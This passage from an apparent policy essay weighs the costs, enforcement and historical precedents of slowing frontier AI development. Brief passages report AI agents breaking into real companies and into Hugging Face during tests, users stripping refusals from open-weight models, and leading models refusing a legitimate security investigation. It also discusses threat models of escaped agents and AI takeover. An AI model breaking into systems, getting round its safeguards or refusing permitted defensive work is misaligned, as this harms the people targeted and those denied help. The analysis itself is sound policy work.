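A delay still does harm even though trials are slow. A drug that enters trials six months late will usually reach patients six months late, unless hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test. About 63 million people die each year. If AI would be preventing one death in a thousand by the end of the decade, a six-month delay in all its medical benefits would lead to about 32,000 more deaths. At the $1 million per life used earlier for worldwide deaths, that is a loss of $32 billion. If AI would be preventing one death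 in ten, the delay would lead to over three million more deaths, a loss of $3.2 trillion. Anyone who counts possible deaths from an epidemic has to count these deaths too, and value them at the same amount.

### Compliance costs and missing competitors

Rules also cost money to follow, and some companies give up. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. They estimated that, in the long run, users lost about a third of the benefit they would have had from apps. The apps that were never released may matter more than those that left, since nobody can predict which new apps will become popular.

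That law applies to any small firm that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas the proposed frontier rules mostly apply to a few companies that already spend billions. The lesson from the app market would apply more directly if lawmakers later lowered their thresholds enough to cover start-ups. Some supporters of safety testing estimate its full cost, including staff and delay, at about 1 percent of the cost of training. If the industry spent $100 billion a year on training (an invented figure), testing would cost $1 billion a year, the same as the testing rule in the earlier illustrations. Critics reply that no company can separate testing from the rest of its work, so engineers also lose time waiting for results. Even if the cost were five times higher, six months of testing would cost $2.5 billion.

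### A smaller lead over rivals

Chinese developers' best open-weight models are some months behind the leading American ones. If only American companies slowed down for six months, they might lose most of their lead. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. The project wants America to pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

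Nobody has a credible estimate of what the lead itself is worth. If, for example, losing it raised the chance of a war costing $10 trillion by half a percentage point, the expected loss would be $50 billion, twice the break-even cost for the cyberattack. The loss would disappear if rivals slowed down too, so its size depends mostly on whether governments can enforce an agreement.

### The case against delay for people now alive

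The most serious form of the cost objection is that a slowdown could lead to deaths. It comes partly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, though many of its members favour delay because of what future generations would lose if humanity went extinct.

Some critics inside the movement answer that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid might leave no civilisation, but AIs that replaced humanity could build a flourishing one. If their lives had value too, the lasting loss would be the human species, and someone who wants only to maximise welfare has no reason to prefer one species to another. On this view, the usual case for delay depends on a loyalty to humanity that its supporters seldom state.

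The critics grant that AIs might not be conscious, or might care about nothing worthwhile, but they think supporters of delay have rarely argued for either claim. Supporters can reply that caring about human survival for its own sake is not wrong. The moderate argument avoids this dispute because it is based on harm to people and doesn't depend on what might replace them.

Supporters of a slowdown must also answer critics who count only people alive today. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would save about 82 million lives in expectation. But about 68 million people would die in each of those ten years. If AI-driven medicine could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million preventable deaths, about 8 percent of humanity. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

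The weak point is the assumption that, without the pause, AI would prevent every death from the first day. The ten-year pause would still save more lives than it lost if AI could prevent fewer than about 12 percent of the deaths during it. The case for a pause is much weaker for a milder catastrophe. Halving a 2 percent chance of 80 million deaths saves 800,000 lives in expectation, but a ten-year pause would lead to more deaths than that if AI could prevent even one in 850 of the deaths during it. Supporters of the moderate argument should therefore not defend a ten-year halt to all AI on these numbers.

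The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the same trade-off in detail. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something anyway. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years on average. With these numbers, launching it raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the threshold is 33 percent.

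Waiting can be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety work may lower the risk in the meantime. Let p be the share of humanity that an immediate launch would kill on average, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Immediate launch is best if

p × (m₀ + r) ≤ m₀ − m₁

Bostrom assumes that people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence is launched and a 1 in 1,400 chance afterward, if the launch itself doesn't kill everyone. If safety work halves the risk of a fatal launch every year, then in his model people should launch at once when that risk is below about 3.4 percent. If it is 5 percent, they should wait about seven months, and if it is 20 percent, about two and a half years.

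If a catastrophe would kill one person in a hundred, even a 50 percent chance of it, the top of the moderate range, makes p in this formula only half a percent. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if safety work removed more than 99 percent of the risk in a year. On Bostrom's assumptions about life extension, the moderate argument therefore cannot justify any delay to superintelligence.

### Replies to the objection

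Bostrom doesn't treat this as a recommendation. He writes in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he added in the online discussion of the paper that he would not call a view that considers only existing people correct, or endorse it all things considered. He studies it as one part of a more complicated ethics.

His later models also allow for a short pause. He expects safety work to advance fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours building it quickly and then delaying full deployment, often for some months or a few years. That supports a deployment pause better than slower training today. He also finds that much longer waits make sense if ordinary medicine, or AI short of superintelligence, extends lives first. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, although his results depend on it.

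Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of overregulating are "minuscule" beside those of underregulating, and that badly designed rules will mostly just slow things down. Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. Grace compares the fear of such a long stop to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case one never gets warm again.

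Grace's claim about the stakes is persuasive for someone who gives extinction a substantial probability. It helps the moderate argument less, because a limited catastrophe can do less harm than the slowdown needed to prevent it. Grace is probably right that people would not forget about a valuable technology. But Bostrom describes how a pause could last too long without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, they can postpone the launch each time the date arrives. He also warns that a pause could begin too early and discredit later ones, push work into military programmes, or let chips and algorithms accumulate so that progress jumps when it resumes. A fixed end date that lawmakers must vote to extend would address the danger of the pause lasting too long, but not the others.

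A slowdown may also have smaller downsides than its opponents assume if it preserves most of AI's benefits. Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, proposes that the US and China temporarily pause frontier research, and it still expects unprecedented economic growth under this plan.

### How the reason for optimism changes the cost

People think extinction unlikely for different reasons, and those reasons affect how much they should expect to lose from a delay. Someone who expects AI to remain limited should also expect modest benefits from it, so a delay would sacrifice little. The loss would be much greater for someone who expects powerful AI that humans can control, because they should expect enormous benefits. Someone who dismisses extinction because AI is overhyped can't consistently oppose a slowdown on the grounds that AI is about to cure cancer.

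Economists' forecasts are as far apart as these two views. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* describes forecasts ranging from a world barely different from today's to explosive growth. The table shows the estimated losses from the six-month slowdown under each view, assuming that the gains build up evenly over ten years. The limited case uses the Penn Wharton forecast, doubles the value of AI to American users, and assumes that AI prevents one death in a thousand. The powerful case uses the Goldman Sachs upper figure, multiplies the value to users by ten, and assumes that AI prevents one death in ten. Apart from the two output forecasts, these assumptions are invented.

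| Loss from a six-month slowdown | AI stays limited | AI becomes powerful and safe |
|---|---|---|
| Services to American users | $92 billion | $820 billion |
| American output | $225 billion | $4.5 trillion |
| Deaths worldwide, at $1 million each | $32 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| Total if all progress arrives six months late | About $350 billion | About $8.5 trillion |
| Total if developers catch up within six months | About $17 billion | About $420 billion |

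The earlier illustrations gave break-even costs of $25 billion for reducing the risk of a cyberattack, $65 billion for an epidemic in America, and $400 billion for a catastrophe with 80 million deaths. If AI stays limited and developers catch up quickly, the slowdown costs less than any of these amounts. If AI stays limited but developers never catch up, only reducing the risk of the 80-million-death catastrophe could justify the slowdown. If AI becomes powerful and safe, the slowdown costs more than any of the three amounts, even when developers catch up quickly. Compliance costs would barely change the totals, but losing a lead could change them substantially.

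The comparison is generous to the slowdown because the break-even costs assume a rule that removes a quarter of a decade's risk. If six months without progress only suspended a constant risk, they would remove a twentieth of the decade's risk. The break-even costs would then fall to $5 billion, $13 billion and $80 billion, and even the cheapest version of the slowdown would be worthwhile only in the case of 80 million deaths.

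If AI progress catches up quickly after a slowdown, little is lost, but capability jumps suddenly. A law that limited the speed of progress after the slowdown would prevent the jump but push the loss towards the higher total.

The same test makes a slowdown harder to justify for people who think AI will stay limited. If future models will be only slightly better than today's, most of the danger must come from models that already exist, and halting training would do little about hackers who have copies of them. On this view, a slowdown would sacrifice little but would not be very useful. These people should care more about offline backups, DNA screening, and keeping unreliable systems away from power grids.

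Marcus's belief in human resilience is a different reason for thinking extinction unlikely, and someone who shares it could still expect AI to become powerful, bring large benefits, and cause terrible disasters that most people survive. If that person put the chance of 80 million deaths at 10 percent, removing a quarter of the risk would be worth $2 trillion. That would justify the slowdown if it cost $420 billion, but not if it cost $8.5 trillion.

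Bostrom's formula is just as sensitive to the expected benefits. If safety work halved the risk every year and a successful launch added one year to average life expectancy instead of more than a thousand, waiting would be worthwhile once the chance of a catastrophe killing one person in a hundred exceeded about 8.5 percent. If the launch added only a month, the threshold would be about 0.7 percent.

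Li Gan similarly finds that the cheapest source of extra computing power for safety research depends on how much more useful AI would become to customers by the end of the frontier period. If it would become much more useful, laboratories should take the computing power from today's customers and keep capability research on schedule. If the improvement would be small, they should take some from capability research as well, which slows progress. People who expect little from future AI therefore have the better economic case for a slowdown.

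### Who pays, and what a narrower pause would save

The survey of users suggests that a small group would lose most of the value. Half of the users would give up AI for a month for about $11, far below the average of $124.50. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from card payments that only about 2.9 percent of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, and that younger and richer people were the most likely to pay. For these groups, a slowdown would mostly mean waiting longer for a better product.

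Delays in medicine would harm patients as well as companies. A government could compensate a company for lost sales, but not a patient who died before a treatment arrived. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from early success with AI and the least time to wait for it. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off therefore strengthens the case against delay. But the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic might include people who had never used AI or shared in its profits.

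Both groups would be better off with a pause limited to dangerous uses. If a government switched off every AI tool for six months, American users alone would lose about $92 billion at the July 2026 value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of these users look things up, get practical advice or write with AI. If unsupervised hacking and detailed help with pathogens account for 2 percent of the total value, an invented and probably generous share, suspending only those uses for six months would cost about $1.8 billion. That would be worthwhile if it removed even 2 percent of the decade's risk of the $500 billion cyberattack.

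A narrow pause, like a pause on public release, would not prevent accidents in a developer's own test environment. It would also need exceptions for security teams that use AI to find flaws before criminals do, and for biologists whose work resembles making poisons. If regulators defined dangerous biology too broadly, the pause would delay vaccines and cancer drugs, and much of the advantage of keeping it narrow would be lost.

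## Whether a slowdown can be enforced

Every estimate of a slowdown's value depends on developers obeying it. A government needs a way to detect violations and a penalty that makes them unprofitable. A ban on releasing a model is fairly easy to police, because a company can't sell a product without telling customers it exists. Limits on training and internal use are harder to police, because both happen out of public view.

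### What inspectors have to see

Enforcement would naturally start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones and only a few companies can make them. A government that records who buys these chips knows roughly who is able to train such a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty for tracking them. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

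Scher and colleagues reject registering only new chips, although this would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if those chips are a small share of the total.

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a small city. But nobody outside can tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers, because the same chips can do both. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell the difference, and hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later replace some of the visits.

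Inspectors can check a developer's account of a training run with simple arithmetic. Ten thousand H100s working at half their rated speed for 30 days perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer reports a training run below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, it has to explain what else the chips did that month.

Internal use is the hardest for a regulator to detect, because a model that helps staff design its successor puts much the same load on the chips as one that answers customers. Even the developer may not know what its models are doing. Cain (2026) reports in *China has subverted the AI race* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own tests in July 2026 and found three occasions on which its model Claude had broken into a real company. The earliest break-in was in April. Two of the three companies learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them, so a regulator that relied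 on complaints from victims would have heard about one break-in at most.

### Who watches, and what a cheat risks

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, already know who is using thousands of chips and for how long. A law could make them check customers' identities and report large jobs. But the biggest developers run some of their own data centres, a customer can split a job between providers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in AI labs they would have to report on.

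Evaluators who work inside the laboratories, as Amodei proposes, can see much more, provided the laboratories have to let them in. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. A government regulator with a legal right of entry doesn't need a laboratory's permission, though it may struggle to hire people who understand what they find.

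A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. If ignoring a slowdown is worth $2 billion and inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to be more than $8 billion. California's maximum of $1 million is far too small, and so is the EU's 3 percent of revenue, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If inspectors caught nine cheats in ten, a fine of about $2.2 billion would be enough, so better monitoring can partly replace harsher penalties. A regulator could also remove the gain by forbidding the company to release the model or ordering cloud providers to cut off its access to chips.

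### Algorithmic progress

A fixed limit on computing power weakens as fast as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. At the estimated rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval.

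The same problem applies to the 16 chips that people may keep unmonitored. At half speed, they would need about four years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After four years of algorithmic progress, they could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. A government could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

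Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a long halt last. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That is few enough to track, but it would mean monitoring many people who have done nothing wrong.

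A short slowdown mostly avoids this problem. The same trend reduces the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, compared with 59,000 in ten years. Supporters of the moderate argument have little reason to want a ten-year halt, so they can rely on a limit on chips without restricting research.

### Models that are already public

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and later that month it published the model's trained parameters. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls it the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one. Cain reports that independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index at launch, behind two American systems. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of the parameters, and users can remove the model's refusals, a procedure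 known as abliteration.

Open-weight models help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its security team tried to use leading American models to reconstruct the attack, but the models refused because the request looked like hacking. The team then downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. A strict law on open-weight models would have left the team without a model to use unless it also required American companies to serve legitimate investigators.

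Open-weight models also give customers an alternative to American products. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If a slowdown held back American products, some customers would switch to Chinese ones, and American regulators would have less say over what customers used.

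### Competition law

White reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call to slow down. More than a thousand people, including Amodei and senior researchers from several laboratories, had already signed a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson complains that most of these people then go back to work and build more powerful AI.

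AI laboratories can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and anyone they injure can sue for three times the damage. Safety is a weak defence. A society of professional engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument and said it belonged before Congress. Laboratories that agreed to postpone their next models could expect a similar ruling.

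Competition law is much less of an obstacle to a binding rule than to a voluntary agreement between companies. Companies may lobby together for a law, and if the law sets the pace, they don't need an agreement with one another. Anyone who believes the laboratories want to slow down but can't trust their rivals should therefore prefer a statute to an open letter. Sharing safety findings also carries less legal risk than agreeing on release dates.

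### The China objection

An American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and they are close behind. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally estimate the American lead at around six months. This estimate is rough, and comparing public models may understate the lead because American laboratories hold back some of their strongest ones. The United States also has far better access to advanced chips. In July, however, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described the lead as shrinking.

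Many Americans conclude that restraint is pointless. Alyssa Farah Griffin, who worked in Trump's first White House, wrote in a post that Marcus reproduces that it is "meaningless for the US to self-regulate when China continues advancing". House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge. Leavy (2026) makes the same complaint about Amodei's proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

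Thompson often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't because China would have to slow down too, and China won't. He noticed that people who defended American strategy this way kept admitting that they knew little about China, so for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) he consulted a dozen people who know the country well.

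One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off slowing down but each gains by racing while the other slows. But he doubts that losing the race would be as disastrous as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggests. Bessent has said that China could use superintelligence to demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and permanently dominate the United States. Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe. If they are right, giving up a few months of the lead is a drawback to weigh against others, and the second step no longer holds in every case.

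The claim that China won't slow down had strong support in September. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met on the 24th, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that both governments had rejected the idea. Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and China's foreign ministry called the American warnings "fear-mongering". In November, according to Reuters, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave America far behind China. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, see the debate as an attempt to contain China. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face such risks and suggested that Chinese developers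 might need to speed up.

Marcus responds by proposing a deal. The best reason to think one is possible is that the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear AI it can't control. White reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information. By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. But a government that wants to control AI may not want to slow it down. Martin Chorzempa, another of Thompson's experts, says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can rely on American work on alignment and security. If so, they have little reason to accept a slowdown.

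Any deal also has to settle what happens to the American lead. If both countries freeze their capabilities, China stays behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept permanent second place and that the United States must threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. A common ceiling on capabilities would let China catch up, which would make the deal easier for China to sign but harder for an American president to defend. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, would give China more motive to agree by making it "properly scared" of AI, too.

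### The draft treaty and the Paris Call

The November 2025 draft treaty shows what strict international enforcement would involve. It would limit new training runs to about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council, and each could use its own intelligence, as well as joint inspections, to check that the other was complying. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other members could then act to disrupt its project. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked.

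Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposed treaty. They see no political will for it yet and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. They can't predict how well inspections would catch a secret state project. A country that withdrew might need little time to build superintelligence, because the chips would still exist. New methods that need less training could undermine the treaty, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers.

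They also write that humanity could probably survive AI-driven wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that a takeover by AI is the main reason for their plan. They invite people who don't fear a takeover to support the halt anyway. Given the downsides worked out earlier, people who expect only survivable disasters should reject a halt that lasts for decades. They should be especially wary of the last stage of enforcement, disrupting another country's data centres, because it could start a war.

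People who think extinction is unlikely could still support some of the measures needed to enforce a slowdown. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI if governments decide to. They argue that the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and instability between states, which matters even to someone who thinks alignment will be easy. A chip register and trained inspectors cost much less than a halt, and a conditional pause would be hard to enforce without them.

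The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, is much milder. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the initial signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A slightly later version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but removes the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also adds verification to the areas where the signatories want immediate results.

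The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent joined the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut down models, including during training and internal use, but only for operations they control, which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models.

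The Paris Call therefore can't enforce a slowdown. Its most useful part for the moderate argument may be its plan for rapid alerts about serious incidents. A warning about an escaped agent or a new method of attack helps every country that receives it, whether or not China has signed.

### Why partial compliance can still help

People who expect extinction have good reason to insist on a worldwide agreement. If anyone who builds superintelligence will almost certainly lose control of it, stopping four developers out of five only changes who builds it. Many lesser harms, though, can be partly prevented. A country that halves the number of hospitals hit by ransomware, for example, prevents about half the harm.

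The same is true of a single large disaster if each developer is unlikely to cause it. Suppose five developers each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

Suppose five developers each have the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 90 percent, the total risk is 99.999 percent, and it falls only to 90 percent when four of them stop. If the chance is 1 percent, the total risk is about 4.9 percent, and it falls to 1 percent when four stop, a reduction of about four-fifths. Partial compliance therefore removes a larger share of the risk when each developer is less dangerous. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can apply the same reasoning to extinction.

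The calculation assumes that the fifth developer behaves as before. If it wins the others' customers and hurries to exploit its advantage, its chance of causing a catastrophe might rise from 1 to 2 percent, still well below 4.9 percent.

### When attackers switch to another model

A slowdown may not prevent misuse, because attackers can switch models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers behind the autumn's rise in AI-assisted hacks in Britain combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. A halt to frontier training in California would not have removed the open models these attackers were already using.

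The $500 billion cyberattack has a 20 percent chance of happening, so its expected loss is $100 billion. Suppose the leading laboratories' models account for 60 percent of that risk and a rule prevents all misuse of them. If no attackers switch to other models, the rule reduces the expected loss by $60 billion. If four out of five switch to open models that work just as well, the reduction is only $12 billion. If those open models do half as much damage, it is $36 billion. The value of restricting the leading laboratories therefore depends on how far behind the open models are, and a slowdown by the United States alone would shrink that gap over time.

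If Chinese developers are fast followers, slower progress in America might slow them down too, since they would have less to copy. An American slowdown would then delay even models that American law doesn't cover. But nobody seems to have measured how large this effect would be, and Moonshot and DeepSeek both say they aim to build artificial general intelligence themselves.

Resold access is easier to deal with. Laboratories can check who their customers are and cut off accounts that many people share. A law could require this without slowing development, though some attackers would presumably move to open models.

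### Which harms need an international agreement

Domestic rules can provide most of the protection against accidents inside a laboratory. Better containment at an American company such as OpenAI reduces the total risk whatever China does, because preventing an escape there doesn't make one more likely in China. China also has a selfish reason to contain its own agents, since an escaped agent could damage Chinese networks first. Job loss is also mainly a domestic matter, because a government can tax and regulate employers' use of AI wherever the model comes from, although foreign firms may still undercut those employers.

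Patching and offline backups probably do more against cyberattacks than delaying AI would, because they protect a hospital from any attacker, including one who uses an old model or no AI. Marcus reports that Jason Clinton of Anthropic thinks the current bad period might last only a year or two. A deployment pause could help in the meantime if security teams got new models a few months before everyone else and used them to repair software. That advantage would last only until an open-weight model caught up, so the pause wouldn't help organisations that hadn't installed the repairs by then.

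Preventing biological misuse requires several measures. Domestic rules can require safeguards on commercial models, but keeping the most dangerous capabilities out of open-weight models requires an agreement that includes China. Screening DNA orders works regardless of which model an attacker has used. Screening also needs international cooperation, because a customer refused by one company can try another abroad, but governments can agree to it without limiting anyone's progress in AI.

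Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. They point out that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against, and that attackers may strike before defenders catch up. They think at least one such technology is almost certain to appear. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone when a single failure would end humanity. If the catastrophe would be limited, though, a measure that prevents most attacks is valuable even if one eventually succeeds. The biology experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected screening and model safeguards together to cut the yearly risk by nearly three-quarters.

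An international agreement matters most for preventing runaway self-improvement. A swarm of agents that took over the internet would harm every country wherever it started, and neither software patches nor DNA screening would stop a laboratory from building it. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States and China both halted, developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the halt worldwide.

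## What pauses and rules in other technologies achieved and cost

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies before, and both sides of the AI debate cite the results. Supporters of a slowdown point to the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, to aviation, and to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Opponents point to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. To compare these cases fairly, we can ask the same five questions about each: how likely the harm seemed, how large it could have been, what people restricted and for how long, what ended the restriction, and what the world gained and lost.

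### Three temporary halts

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different species. Some feared that a harmless laboratory bacterium might pick up a gene for a toxin or for cancer and then infect people. Nobody could quantify the danger. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) expected estimates of the risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first".

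On 26 July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international meeting had assessed them. Many scientists protested, but all observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, the following February and ended the halt after seven months. They let most experiments resume under containment that matched the estimated risk, but ruled out a few, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this scheme. Some work required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

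The danger of recombinant DNA experiments turned out to be minimal. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that biologists had done millions of them in 20 years without incident. The NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence came in, and by 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated. Useful products took longer to arrive than people at Asilomar had predicted, but Berg and Singer attributed this to the difficulty of the work.

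Some scientists had expected precautions to burden research far more than they did. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting in 1973 that safety measures would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer, and argued that researchers should accept some risk. Congress never passed a law on the subject, though some cities made their own rules. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry establish itself there, though Harvard and MIT might have attracted the industry anyway.

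Asilomar is good evidence that a short halt can do little harm and that rivals will sometimes observe one, but not that a halt prevents disasters, since there was apparently none to prevent. The scientists also had less to lose than AI companies do. Most depended on NIH grants, and no business yet relied on the experiments they gave up.

The second halt concerned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. In 2011 two laboratories altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Experts then disagreed about the odds of an accident. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier,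 who led one of the ferret experiments, allowed for his own laboratory's precautions and expected one such pandemic in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times higher than Fouchier's estimate.

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause cut off 21 studies, according to Discover, though the NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that a 1,000-page assessment commissioned by the government's advisers put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an American accident at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. The assessment estimated that an escaped natural influenza virus would kill 4 million to 80 million people, and the upper figure equals Marcus's threshold for a catastrophe.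 If that death toll is typical of such pandemics, the expected loss is between 80 and 80,000 lives a year.

The pause on funding gain-of-function research ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The level of risk was still unsettled. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* quotes Inglesby, who would have liked to see the procedure working before the pause ended. Lipsitch pointed out a loophole in the requirement that researchers show no safer method could answer their question. They could choose a question that only a dangerous experiment could answer.

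No pandemic came from such research during those three years, but that is little evidence that the pause worked. Even at the assessment's highest estimate of the risk, there was a 99.7 percent chance that no American accident would have caused one in that time without a pause. The losses are just as hard to measure, because nobody knows what the stalled experiments would have found. The dispute returned in July 2026, when the Trump administration announced an end to federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function work, effective in mid-November. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that American microbiologists object that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The precedent is limited for AI, because frontier developers don't depend on government grants.

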